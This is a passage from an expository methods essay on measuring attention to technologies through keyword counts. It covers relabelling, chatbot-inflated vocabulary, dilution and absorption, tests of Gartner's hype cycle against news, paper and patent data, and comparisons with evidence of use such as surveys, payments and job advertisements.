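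Analysts can also do the relabelling themselves. Méndez Isla and colleagues include linear and logistic regression in their list because these methods underlie many machine learning models. Statisticians used both long before "machine learning" became a popular label. Logistic regression is the most frequent term in the corpus, appearing in 11% of the papers, while "machine learning" appears in 8%. Many of the 4.9 million papers may therefore be by researchers who would not call their work machine learning.

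### What AI-assisted writing does to word counts

Authors have been using chatbots to help write their abstracts since late 2022, and chatbots use certain words unusually often. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for these words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the actual share of abstracts containing it. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and "underscores" almost 14 times.

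In 2024, 454 words exceeded their thresholds, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. Almost all the excess words in 2021 were content words, such as the drug name "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, which could appear in a paper on any subject.

Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, developed a better estimate and applied it to 1.19 million full papers. They start from a minimum:

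minimum share of AI-assisted texts = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. Some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so the formula divides the 17-point difference by 0.67, the expected share of abstracts without the word. This gives a minimum of 25% of abstracts that were AI-assisted. Large sets of marker words give higher minimums, because an AI-assisted text is more likely to contain at least one word from the set. Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest statistically stable minimum as their estimate, which for December 2025 is 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

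The estimate depends on extending the linear trend from 2018–2022 by three years. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may have begun to copy the chatbots' style, or to avoid it. The result agrees with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used language models for writing. Methods that compare papers with specially generated AI text give less stable estimates. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites two for computer science abstracts, up to 17.8% and about 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of models and prompts.

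Someone who counts mentions of technologies needs to know whether chatbots also change the technologies' names. The evidence so far suggests that they mostly keep the common ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compares human abstracts with versions that a language model wrote or rewrote. The most frequent words overlap heavily and include "learning" and "model", but the AI versions use words such as "novel" and "demonstrate" more often. This evidence is indirect, because a list of the most frequent words reveals little about whether chatbots change rare names or spell out abbreviations.

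Screening a whole vocabulary for rising terms can return mostly style words. In Kobak and colleagues' data, they make up 83% of the words that such a screen would return for 2024, and they would probably also top the list. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, examined 149,452 civil engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. "Sustainable" and "underscore" have similar background frequencies, but "sustainable" was at most 96% above its trend in any year, while "underscore" was about 2,600% above its trend in 2025. Sorting by growth would therefore rank "sustainable", which reflects one of the main research movements of the period, far below "underscore", a word that chatbots tend to use.

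Removing the words that appear on published lists of style words solves much of this problem. Restricting the search to noun phrases also solves much of it, because 80% of the style words that Kobak and colleagues found are verbs or adjectives. However, someone has to decide which words count as style words, and a word like "enhance" may be part of a technical term.

Author keywords may need more care than abstracts. When *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) had language models reproduce the keywords of existing papers, the models' keywords contained 6,308 distinct words, compared with 3,053 in the originals. If authors let a chatbot choose their keywords, papers on one technology could be listed under more names, and the count for its usual name would fall. The experiment doesn't show how many authors do this.

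Comparing countries gives a rough check on whether AI-assisted writing explains a term's rise. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025 had AI assistance, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom. If use of a technology's name grows equally fast in both countries, AI-assisted writing is unlikely to be the main cause. If it grows only in South Korea, the cause could be AI-assisted writing or a difference in research interests, and the analyst has to read some of the papers to find out which.

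### Fashions in project management

Pollack and Adler show how hard it can be to tell a passing fashion in research from a change in keywords. They combined 94,472 project management records from Scopus and the Web of Science, covering 1962 to 2012, and used Kleinberg's burst detection to find terms that had suddenly become popular. They then looked for terms that had fallen, after a burst, to a negligible proportion of their former frequency. They called these "evanescent emphases" rather than fads because calling a subject a fad can damage the standing of the people who study it.

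| Keyword | Peak share of articles | Share in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Curricula | 16% (2001) | 1% |
| Students | 12% (2001) | 2% |
| Costs | 12% (2004) | 3% |
| Contracts | 8% (2004) | 1% |
| Investment | 7% (2004) | 1% |
| Information systems | 8% (2008 and 2010) | Under 1% |
| Research projects | 6% (2008) | Under 1% |

It is hard to believe that project management researchers nearly stopped caring about costs and contracts, which is what the table means if taken literally. The fall of "information systems" from 8% to under 1% in two years is also very fast for a change in research, since many of the 2012 papers must have been under way in 2010.

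In the abstracts, words beginning with "student" and "cours" also peaked and declined, but then recovered somewhat, and Pollack and Adler conclude that education remained a popular subject. A change in how papers were labelled could explain why the keywords show a different trend. Pollack and Adler used author keywords where they existed and index terms otherwise, so a change in the mix of records, or in how the databases indexed them, could have removed several common keywords at once.

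They warn that they tracked terms and not the concepts behind them. They advise trusting a trend more when several related terms move together, as "curricula" and "students" did. This helps when the popularity of a single word has changed, but it helps less when indexing has changed, because an indexer who stops using one label may also stop using related ones. Agreement between keywords and abstracts is better evidence, because different people often write them.

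### Five causes of a falling count

A technology's keyword count or share can fall for at least five reasons, but only two of them, abandonment and replacement, mean that researchers are using the technology less.

| Cause | What has happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Researchers have given up the technology, and no rival has taken over its task | All its names decline, even in methods sections, and its former users turn to other problems |
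| Replacement | Researchers do the same task with a rival | Papers on the task continue, name the rival and often compare it with the old technology |
| Absorption | The work continues under a broader name | Papers under the broader name still fit the old definition |
| Too ordinary to mention | Researchers use the technology but no longer name it in titles, abstracts or keywords | Mentions continue in methods sections, and papers report results that require it |
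| Dilution | Other subjects have grown faster | The number of papers is steady or rising, and only the share has fallen |

Dilution is the easiest to check, because the check needs only the count and the total number of papers. At ACL, the number of papers on "neural machine translation" peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022. The conference grew from 1,651 papers to 4,547 between 2022 and 2025, so a flat count means the topic lost almost two-thirds of its share. Dilution doesn't explain why the topic didn't grow with the conference. The word "neural" may have become redundant, because hardly anyone now builds a translation system without a neural network. Counting "machine translation" with and without the adjective would test this.

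The term "pre-trained language models" seems to have been absorbed into a broader one. It peaked at ACL in 2021, and Khanbayov and Kurban say that the broader label for large language models then replaced it. Large language models are also pre-trained, so the old term still describes them. Research on language models was growing fast over the same years, so researchers hadn't abandoned the subject. But some of the methods from 2021 may have disappeared along with the name. In 2021, many researchers adapted a modest-sized model to each task by training it further, whereas many now write instructions for a much larger one. Comparing the papers themselves would show how much of the old work continues under the new label, but Khanbayov and Kurban did not do this.

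The decline in papers on neural radiance fields is more likely due to replacement by another technique than to a change of vocabulary. Neural radiance fields use a neural network to store a three-dimensional scene and show it from new angles. The topic peaked at CVPR in 2023, with 31 papers. A competing technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many soft-edged blobs, appeared as a topic there in 2024 and reached about 38 papers in 2025. Each technique accounted for 1.3% of the conference's papers in its best year so far.

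Khanbayov and Kurban offer two explanations for the decline of radiance fields. In one passage they suggest that some researchers moved to diffusion models, and in another they point to splatting. The timing fits both. Splatting is the more direct competitor because it does the same job, while researchers can use a diffusion model together with a radiance field. To decide between the explanations, an analyst could check what the researchers who wrote the 31 papers published next, and whether papers on splatting use radiance fields as their baseline.

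People can also stop mentioning a technology because it has succeeded. The sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for ideas that become such common knowledge that people stop citing their source. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, apply the phrase to technologies in job advertisements. Employers don't mention electricity or air conditioning, although nearly every office has both. Kalyani and colleagues therefore restrict their study to relatively recent technologies that employers still have a reason to mention.

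Khanbayov and Kurban list "transformer", the neural network design behind today's large language models, among the topics with modest and variable growth, and interpret this as dilution. The cause may be a change in vocabulary. Papers on large language models have multiplied, and nearly all of those models are transformers, but an author who writes "large language model" no longer needs to name the design. Counting the keyword would therefore miss most of the technology's influence when that influence was greatest.

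### The decline of regression

Several of these causes can overlap, as they do in the data of Méndez Isla and colleagues. The share of linear and logistic regression in their machine learning corpus has fallen since 2016, especially in the health, life and social sciences. They conclude that methods built for prediction, such as deep learning, are displacing methods that help researchers understand how variables are related. This would be important because doctors and social scientists have traditionally wanted models they could interpret.

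Some replacement has probably occurred, but part of the measured decline could come from the counting rule. In the yearly charts, each paper has a weight of 1, split equally among the listed terms it mentions. Suppose 100 papers mention logistic regression and no other listed term, giving it a total weight of 100. A few years later, another 100 papers use it in the same way, but half of them also describe their work as "machine learning", which is on the list too. Those 50 papers now contribute only 0.5 each, so the total for logistic regression drops to 75, even though just as many papers use it.

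Méndez Isla and colleagues also compare each technique with the growth of science as a whole. As they describe the calculation, they divide the yearly growth of a term's share of the machine learning corpus by the yearly growth of all publications in the domain. A ratio below 1 is supposed to mean that the technique is growing more slowly than the domain, but the ratio can fall below 1 even when the technique is growing faster. Suppose the machine learning corpus grows by 20% in a year, the domain grows by 5%, and a technique keeps a constant share of the corpus. Papers on the technique also grow by 20%, four times as fast as the domain, yet the ratio is 1.00 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.95. Comparing the number of papers on the technique with the number of all papers would avoid this problem.

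The same study also makes a simpler comparison of each technique's share of a field's publications before and after 2015. Regression's share fell in medicine, engineering and agriculture but held steady or grew slightly in the social sciences, business and economics.

Regression may also have become too ordinary to mention. The search covers only titles and abstracts, and a medical researcher can report an adjusted odds ratio, which usually comes from a logistic regression, without naming the method. An analyst could count the abstracts that contain "adjusted odds ratio". If that number holds steady while the number containing "logistic regression" falls, medical researchers are probably still using the method. Searching full texts would be more direct, since the methods section normally names the statistical model.

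The share of deep learning papers that mention convolutional neural networks, which analyse images, levelled off and then fell after 2021. Méndez Isla and colleagues attribute this to transformers, which made these networks redundant for many tasks. But the fall may also reflect a change of vocabulary, because an author who still uses a convolutional network may write only "deep learning" in the abstract.

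### Counting the whole term family

Relabelling is easiest to see when the analyst adds the old and new names together and counts each paper once. In this invented example, the new name seems to take off while the amount of research stays the same:

| Papers | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With the old name | 200 | 50 |
| With the new name | 0 | 170 |
| With both names | 0 | 20 |
| With at least one name | 200 | 200 |

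Finding all the names is difficult. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) describes one approach, which starts with a few core terms, retrieves the papers that contain them, looks for further terms in those papers and repeats the search. The paper itself uses a different method, which places terms in a mathematical space according to how authors use them and takes the cluster around "deep learning" as the family. Both approaches can find names that the analyst didn't know, but they can also pick up the names of rival technologies, which appear in similar sentences. A cluster around "neural radiance fields" might well include "Gaussian splatting", and the family count would then hide the replacement of one technology by the other.

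Even searching with a long list of names misclassifies some papers. In a hand check reported in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), 17 of 100 papers that contained at least one AI term did not appear to use AI methods. In a second sample of 100 papers that the preprint server arXiv files under AI subjects, the combination of field labels and AI terms missed 12. With samples of this size, the true error rates could be about 11% to 26% for the first check and 7% to 20% for the second. With errors this large, the analyst should again check samples from both ends of the period.

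Even a search for a family of names misses papers that use the technology without naming it, so this test can't rule out that the technology has become too ordinary to mention.

### Following citations instead of words

Authors can change their vocabulary overnight, but they usually go on citing the work they build on. Analysts can use this by grouping papers that have many references in common:

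similarity = shared references ÷ √(references in the first paper × references in the second)

If two papers have 40 and 90 references and share 12, their similarity is 12 ÷ √(40 × 90), or 0.2. Software groups similar papers into clusters, and the analyst lists the most common names for the technology in each cluster by year. When a cluster continues but its main name changes, relabelling or absorption is likely. When a second cluster grows beside the first and often cites it, a rival technology may be taking over.

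Citations share some of the weaknesses of words. Merton's obliteration affects citations directly, since authors stop citing the source of a method once everyone knows it. A researcher who adopts a fashionable label may also add a few fashionable references, which moves the paper towards the new cluster. Clustering papers by citation also requires complete reference lists, which many OpenAlex records lack.

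### Comparing papers under the old and new names

If two names refer to the same work, papers using either name should cover the same subjects. To test this, an analyst can take papers from the years when both names were in use, delete the names and measure how similar the two sets of texts are. Software that Méndez Isla and colleagues use for another purpose would suit this comparison. It turns each title and abstract into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists, and then averages the lists for each technique.

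A similarity score between papers using the old name and papers using the new one means little without reference scores. The analyst can get a high reference score by comparing two random halves of the papers under the old name, which certainly share a subject, and a low one by comparing papers on the old technology with papers on an unrelated one. If the two halves score 0.95, the old and new names 0.93, and the unrelated technology 0.60, the two names cover nearly the same subject matter. The analyst should delete words typical of chatbot writing before computing any of these scores. Otherwise, papers from 2025 may differ from those of 2020 only because a language model edited them.

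Similar subject matter doesn't prove that the technology is the same. Papers on radiance fields and on splatting both discuss scenes, cameras and image quality, so they would probably score high on similarity although the techniques differ. Conversely, if a technique moves from physics journals to medical ones, the words around it will change even if the technique does not. A word's meaning can also depend on its setting. As Leydesdorff and Hellsten point out, a "shortage of energy" in daily life has little to do with energy as physicists define it.

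### Asking experts to label a blind sample

Experts can judge whether two papers use the same technique in substance, which software can't do. The analyst first writes a definition of the technology that doesn't mention any of its names. Then the analyst draws papers from early and late years, removes the names, dates and journal titles, and mixes the papers. Two experts independently decide whether each paper fits the definition.

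To check whether a new name describes old work, experts can read a sample of 100 papers that use it and count how many fit the definition of the old technology. If 90 fit (95% interval 83% to 94%), most of the new name's count comes from relabelling or absorption. If only 30 fit (95% interval 22% to 40%), most of the papers are about something else. A sample of 100 is large enough to tell these cases apart, but too small to detect a change of a few percentage points between years.

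Blinding is never perfect, because a specialist may guess the year from a dataset or a type of computer chip. Experts also disagree about where one technology ends and another begins, and those who built their careers on the old method may identify it in too many papers. Abstracts often leave out the details needed to decide, so the experts may have to read full papers, which is slow and expensive.

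The choice of sample also limits what the experts can find. If every paper in it contains either the old name or the new one, the experts cannot tell from the sample whether the technology has become too ordinary to mention. To test for that, the analyst has to sample papers on a task the technology performs, such as translating text, whether or not they name the technology, and ask the experts which technique each paper uses.

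## Whether attention to technologies follows a hype cycle

When mentions of a technology fall, some analysts conclude that it has entered a temporary slump that most successful technologies go through. This idea comes from the hype cycle, a chart that Jackie Fenn introduced in the 1990s at Gartner, a technology advisory firm. If the chart is right, mentions can fall before a technology becomes widely used, and a steep rise in mentions should make buyers cautious.

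### Gartner's curve

The curve rises quickly, drops, and then climbs slowly to a lasting level. Gartner divides it into five phases.

| Phase | Position on the curve | What happens, according to Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | Starting to rise | A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Highest point | The press reports some successes, often alongside many failures |
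| Trough of disillusionment | Low point after the peak | Trials disappoint and some producers fail; investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters |
| Slope of enlightenment | Slow recovery | The benefits become clearer, and more companies pay for pilot projects |
| Plateau of productivity | Levelling off | Mainstream adoption takes off |

Time runs along the horizontal axis. Gartner now labels the vertical axis "expectations", but earlier versions of the chart used "visibility". The two are different, since a thousand articles predicting that a technology will fail make it very visible but express low expectations. Gartner also describes the chart as a picture of maturity and adoption, which neither label covers.

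The hype cycle's shape is commonly explained as the sum of two curves, a short wave of enthusiasm and a slow rise in maturity. Suppose enthusiasm scores 80 in year three, 15 in year five and 5 in year seven, while maturity scores 5, 15 and 40. The totals are 85, 30 and 45, so the line has a peak, a trough and a recovery even though the technology improved throughout. But enthusiasm and maturity have no common unit. If maturity counted for a quarter as much, the totals would be about 81, 19 and 15, and the recovery would disappear.

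Gartner relies on its analysts' judgement and reserves the full research for paying clients. The shape of the curve is also partly the analysts' work. Gartner's Mark Raskino said in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that the firm developed it and has refined it over the years. Outsiders can't repeat the analysts' judgement, so researchers who want to check a technology's position usually start by counting news stories, which others can repeat.

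They add papers and patents because of an older idea that different kinds of document record different stages of development. Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, describe Watts and Porter's 1997 scheme, in which articles in science journals stand for basic research, engineering papers for applied research, patents for development and newspaper articles for application. In what Watts and Porter call the "clean" case, a topic rises and declines in basic research first, and the other sources follow later. If every technology behaved like this, an analyst who found papers past their peak, patents near theirs and news coverage just beginning would know roughly how far the technology had come.

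### Why attention can feed itself

Attention to a technology can rise and fall even if the technology itself doesn't change. Abrahamson (1996) explains in *Management Fashion* how this happens with management techniques, and suggests that almost any technical field may be open to similar swings.

In this explanation, shareholders and employees expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep adopting better ones. It is often hard to tell which methods are efficient, so managers choose those that others believe to be efficient. Consultants, business magazines, management gurus and business schools compete to spot such methods early and promote them. Each new article makes a method look more like progress, which gives more managers a reason to adopt it and more writers a reason to cover it. The belief in a method cannot last, however, because management would no longer seem to be progressing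 if the best method stayed the same for long, so the promoters then need a new one.

Gartner attributes the fall in interest during the trough to disappointing trials, but in Abrahamson's theory interest can fall even if a method works. A chart of news stories would look the same in both cases.

Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their products. The number of articles on quality circles in a business database grew rapidly in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and had returned to its earlier level by 1986. Use also rose and fell. In one survey, nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees said they had adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. Another study estimated that 90% of the 500 largest American companies had adopted them, and a later survey found that more than 80% of those adopters had given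 them up by 1987. The article count therefore reflected use fairly well in this case, although there are too few surveys to show whether the articles or the use declined first.

Interest in a technique can rise and fall for reasons other than fashion. Abrahamson points out that a regulator might require a technique and later drop the requirement, or that a technique might solve a problem that then goes away. Interest can also peak more than once. Articles about employee share ownership went through three swings between 1914 and 1986. Someone who saw the first decline could not have told from the curve that two more rises would follow.

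Expectations can also change the technology itself, because a promise attracts money and researchers whose work may help make it come true. Rantanen (2016), in *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies*, notes that untested technologies generally need positive expectations to get enough resources for development. This complicates Watts and Porter's order, because if publicity helps researchers win grants, the papers may come after the news.

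### Inconsistencies in Gartner's own charts

The most direct test of the hype cycle is to follow technologies through Gartner's charts from year to year. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggest that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

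In 2023, Gartner placed cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI software over the internet, on the slope of enlightenment. Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that a year later Gartner placed them at the bottom of the trough, which meant moving them backwards along an axis that is supposed to represent time. Gartner may have had a good reason, since companies were by then buying newer services built on generative AI, software that produces text or images. If so, the label had come to cover different products, and the two positions do not describe the progress of one technology.

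Some technologies also leave the chart without finishing the cycle. In Gartner (2024), "operational AI systems" disappears because the analysts had merged it into "AI engineering". Anyone who counted only the technologies that reached the plateau would overestimate how often the full cycle occurs.

The time a technology spends in each phase also varies. In *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, Fenn (2002) wrote that internet telephony had long been in the trough and was "finally" moving up the slope. Fenn also placed an unusually large number of technologies in the trough and attributed this to the many new products of the late-1990s investment boom. A technology's position can therefore depend partly on the state of the market. News counts have the same weakness, because coverage of many technologies may fall at once after a crash. Dividing each count by the total number of technology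 stories that year helps correct for this.

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) also studied internet telephony in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, alongside gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that hype patterns vary a lot. In their view, how well a field copes with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another. For example, one failed gene therapy trial need not end the broader belief that doctors will be able to treat disease by altering genes, and that belief may keep money coming in. Three cases can't establish how common each pattern is, but they are enough to show that technologies don't all follow the same one.

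### Looking for the curve in news stories

In one of the earliest tests of the hype cycle with document counts, *An empirical study of the existence of the Hype Cycle*, Jarvenpaa and Makinen (2008) found that the DVD's visibility in the media followed this type of pattern. But the DVD was a known success by then, so its history can't show how many technologies peak in the news and never recover.

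Rantanen studied news articles about a larger sample of 16 waste-management technologies and related concepts, such as waste incineration and landfill gas. The articles came from the United States, Germany and Brazil, from the earliest available to March 2015, but there were too few from Brazil to analyse. Coverage of two technologies closely resembled the hype cycle in the United States, as did coverage of two different ones in Germany. Another three might have been approaching a peak.

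No technology's news coverage closely resembled the curve in both countries. If the curve described how a technology matures, one would expect at least some agreement between the countries, though a technology can catch on earlier in one than in the other. News coverage also depends on local politics and on which newspapers the database includes.

Four close matches in two countries are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose an analyst divides each series of counts into four equal periods, and the averages for those periods come in random order. The second average will be the highest in a quarter of cases, and in half of those the fourth will be higher than the third. So about one series in eight will rise to a peak, fall and partly recover by chance. Sixteen topics in two countries make 32 series, of which about four would show this pattern.

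The calculation shows why a test of the hype cycle needs a rule, written in advance, for what counts as a match, and an estimate of how often data would meet that rule by chance. It doesn't show that the four matches were luck, because Rantanen looked for a closer resemblance than the one used in the calculation, and real news counts do not come in random order.

### Whether papers come before patents and news

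Järvenpää and colleagues tested Watts and Porter's order on biodiesel (a fuel made from plant oils or animal fats), laser cladding (a way of coating metal) and blue LEDs. They searched the titles in four databases for each technology's name and noted the year it first appeared.

| Database | Stage it stands for | Biodiesel | Laser cladding | Blue LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Citation Index | Basic research | 1992 | 1980 | 1975 |
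| Compendex (engineering papers) | Applied research | 1992 | 1981 | 1976 |
| US patents | Development | 1995 | 1993 | 1988 |
| English-language news | Application | 1992 | 2006 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding followed the expected order. Biodiesel appeared in the news and the research databases in the same year, three years before the first patent. The first news headline on blue LEDs came five years before the first patent. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the order may hold for technologies that begin with a scientific discovery, as laser cladding did. Biodiesel grew out of conventional methods that farming organisations had taken up, and was a political subject from early on. Demand for blue LEDs existed long before anyone knew how to make good ones.

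The test is limited because it compares first appearances, while the hype cycle is about peaks. A technology can appear in papers before it appears in the news and still peak in the news first. The first year can also depend on a single article. For all three technologies, papers in the two research databases began within a year of each other, so distinguishing basic from applied research helped little with timing.

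The dates for patents are especially doubtful. The title search found 11 US patents on laser cladding. An earlier study found 580, but it searched more than titles and included European and Japanese databases. An inventor can patent a blue LED under a title such as "light-emitting device", and a title search for the full name would miss it. The real gap between papers and patents may therefore be much shorter than the table shows.

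Total volumes differed even more than dates. In its busiest year, biodiesel appeared in 3,496 news headlines and 391 engineering titles. Laser cladding peaked at 16 headlines and 105 engineering titles a year. Newspapers had far more reason to cover a fuel that affected farmers and drivers than a coating process that only engineers would notice. A small number of news stories is therefore poor evidence that a technology has failed to find uses.

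Blue LEDs also show that research can continue when news interest stalls. News coverage rose steeply, levelled off for about five years and then rose steeply again, while activity in the two research databases kept increasing. Someone who followed only the news might have thought during those five years that the technology was no longer promising. But there were never more than 35 headlines a year, so a few stories could have changed the pattern.

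Järvenpää and colleagues conclude that an analyst can determine only afterwards the order in which papers, patents and news peak. Forecasters therefore cannot use a peak in papers to predict that patents and news will peak next, the use that would matter most to them, unless they already know that the technology follows that order.

### Generative AI and the missing trough

Generative AI is an interesting test because Gartner made its prediction early. In August 2023, Gartner placed the technology at the peak and expected it to bring transformational benefits within two to five years (Architecture & Governance, *Gartner Places Generative AI on the Peak of Inflated Expectations*). A year later, Gartner said it was past the peak (infoDOCKET, *Generative AI is sliding into the trough of disillusionment*, 2024).

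Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) checked this with public data in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*. Their measures, as listed in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, were venture capital investment, the creation of startups, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. If people were losing faith in generative AI, most of these should have fallen.

Measures of interest in generative AI rose overall. Venture capital for generative AI kept growing even though venture funding as a whole had slowed, and the number of AI startups worth more than $1 billion increased. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023 but later recovered. Mora-López and colleagues suspect it dipped because students were on holiday. Media attention went up and down but did not collapse.

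Papers didn't show a slump either. Khanbayov and Kurban's count for language models was far higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year before Gartner's peak.

Mora-López and colleagues suggest that generative AI may have skipped part of the curve because companies offered it free to individuals, so millions of people could try it without waiting for an employer to run a trial. Esade adds that frequent improvements seem to have kept resetting expectations. Both explanations are plausible, but it's impossible to tell from one technology which of them matters, and Mora-López and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

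The results count against a general collapse of interest soon after 2023, but they are weaker evidence that expectations were justified. Venture capitalists invest based on what they expect in the future, so a rise in their investment may mean that hype is still growing. Website traffic shows that people use a product, but not whether a company earns back what it spends on the product. A company could be disappointed with its own AI project while its staff used chatbots every day.

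Gartner's definition of the trough also makes it hard to refute the claim that a technology is in it. Interest is supposed to wane, but investment may continue if the surviving producers improve their products. Generative AI products did improve, so Gartner could accept the investment figures and still say that the technology was in the trough. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* refers to "continued, steady investment" in AI and to its adoption. By July 2026, Gartner expected AI assistants and applications to reach the plateau soon (*The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI*, 2026). A trough in which money, users and papers all increase is very different from the one on the chart, at least as a prediction about attention.

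Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after ChatGPT's launch and found that the hype did not follow the usual course, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026). But five months is too short to observe a trough, so this evidence mainly concerns the rise in attention.

### The case for the cycle as a rule of thumb

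Defenders of the hype cycle can accept much of this and still find it useful. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of the book *Mastering the Hype Cycle* by Fenn and Raskino, explains why. A technology gets publicity before people have much experience with it, so the first buyers often choose it because of excited press coverage and industry gossip, and are then disappointed. Meanwhile the technology becomes more robust and people learn where it works. A company that knows this can wait for better evidence while enthusiasm is high and reconsider the technology after interest has faded.

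*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* describes a historical example that fits the cycle. British investors poured money into railway shares in the nineteenth century until the market crashed, and the railway companies then used the capital they had raised to build out the network. The mania helped to pay for the later success, which is one reason a recovery might follow a peak.

The advice is sensible even if some technologies don't follow the curve, because a buyer can ask for proof of costs and benefits at any time. It is a mistake, though, to treat the curve as a forecast and expect a technology to recover because its coverage has fallen. Railways are famous because they succeeded, so their example doesn't show how often technologies recover after a slump. The review mentions the book's claim to offer managers a "proven" way to anticipate innovation, but the tests described above do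 not support calling it proven.

### What an analyst can infer from a peak

Nobody can recognise a peak when it happens. If papers on a technology fall from 200 to 180 in a year, the drop could easily be due to chance, and even a real decline can reverse, as it did for employee share ownership. Analysts who use a technology's share of all papers and pool several years can still only describe the past, for example by saying that "the share of papers was highest in 2019–2021".

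Comparing papers with news gives more information than either does alone, provided that the search covers the same family of names in both.

| Pattern | Reasonable inference | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| News falls while papers rise | Researchers are still interested after journalists have moved on | Steady progress, or grants that funders awarded during the boom |
| News rises while papers fall | Public attention is growing as research attention declines | A product launch, a political dispute, or hype |
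| Both fall | The technology's name is attracting less attention | Failure, replacement, relabelling, or use so routine that nobody mentions it |
| Both rise | Attention is still growing | Real progress, hype, or both |

The length of the gap between the peak in news and the peak in papers also matters. Suppose news about a technology peaks in 2020 and papers keep rising until 2023. Many of those papers may come from three-year grants awarded at the height of the excitement, so they are weak evidence of whether researchers still believe in the technology. If papers are still rising in 2027, after most of that money has run out, funders must have kept supporting the work after the publicity faded, which is better evidence of lasting interest, though not of success.

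None of these patterns is enough to identify hype, because hype means that attention or expectations have run ahead of performance and use, and an analyst has to measure both. For example, Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The difference reflects expected adoption, and a repeat survey in 2028 could show how much of that expectation was hype.

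## Comparing keyword counts with evidence of use

To find out whether attention to a technology has grown faster than its use, an analyst needs evidence of use from sources other than papers and news stories. There are four main kinds.

| Evidence | What it records | Lag | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of firms or workers | Whether people say they use the technology | Weeks for frequent official surveys, a year or more for occasional ones | Answers depend on the wording, and respondents may not know or may want to look modern |
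| Sales, payments and installations | What customers bought or put in place | Short for payment records, longer when someone has to collect figures from a whole industry | Free and home-made versions are missing, and some purchases go unused |
| Job advertisements | Technologies that employers name when they hire | Advertisements appear quickly, but a firm may hire long before or after it starts using a technology | Existing staff who learn to use it leave no trace, and employers don't name what every office has |
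| Company statements | What executives tell investors | About three months for quarterly calls | Mostly large listed companies, whose executives choose what to talk about |

Payment records cover only the payments that whoever compiles them can see. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure matches an index from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the index as 55.9% for that month and points out that it covers only businesses in Ramp's own transaction data. In an official survey at about the same time, 24% of US businesses said they used AI. Ramp's customers may be more interested in new software than other firms are. The index also counts a firm that pays for a single subscription but leaves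 out one whose staff use only free chatbots, however heavily.

### From patents to job advertisements

Keyword analysts can use software to search job advertisements and company statements for the same phrases as papers or patents. In a 2025 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Kalyani and colleagues did this for more than a thousand technologies. They took the phrases in the full text of about three million patents that US inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014, then narrowed them down in steps.

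| Step | Rule | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Two-word phrases that occur at least twice in a patent | 17 million phrases |
| Novelty | Not found in a sample of everyday American English from before 1970 | 1.5 million phrases |
| Citations | The patents containing the phrase have at least 1,000 adjusted citations in total | 36,563 phrases |
| Wikipedia | The matching Wikipedia page is laid out like a page about a technology | 4,277 phrases on 2,746 pages |
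| Growth | Patents containing the phrase took off at some point after 1976 | 1,899 phrases for 1,286 technologies |

Kalyani and colleagues chose two-word phrases to avoid ambiguous single words such as "cloud". This excludes names like "Bluetooth" and "fracking" unless the analyst adds single words. When they tried adding them, they also picked up unwanted words such as "billable" and "internets".

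The citation step adjusts for the fact that patents in some fields and years get more citations than others:

adjusted citations = citations of the patent ÷ average citations of patents from the same class and year

A patent with 30 citations in a class and year that average 10 therefore counts as 3.

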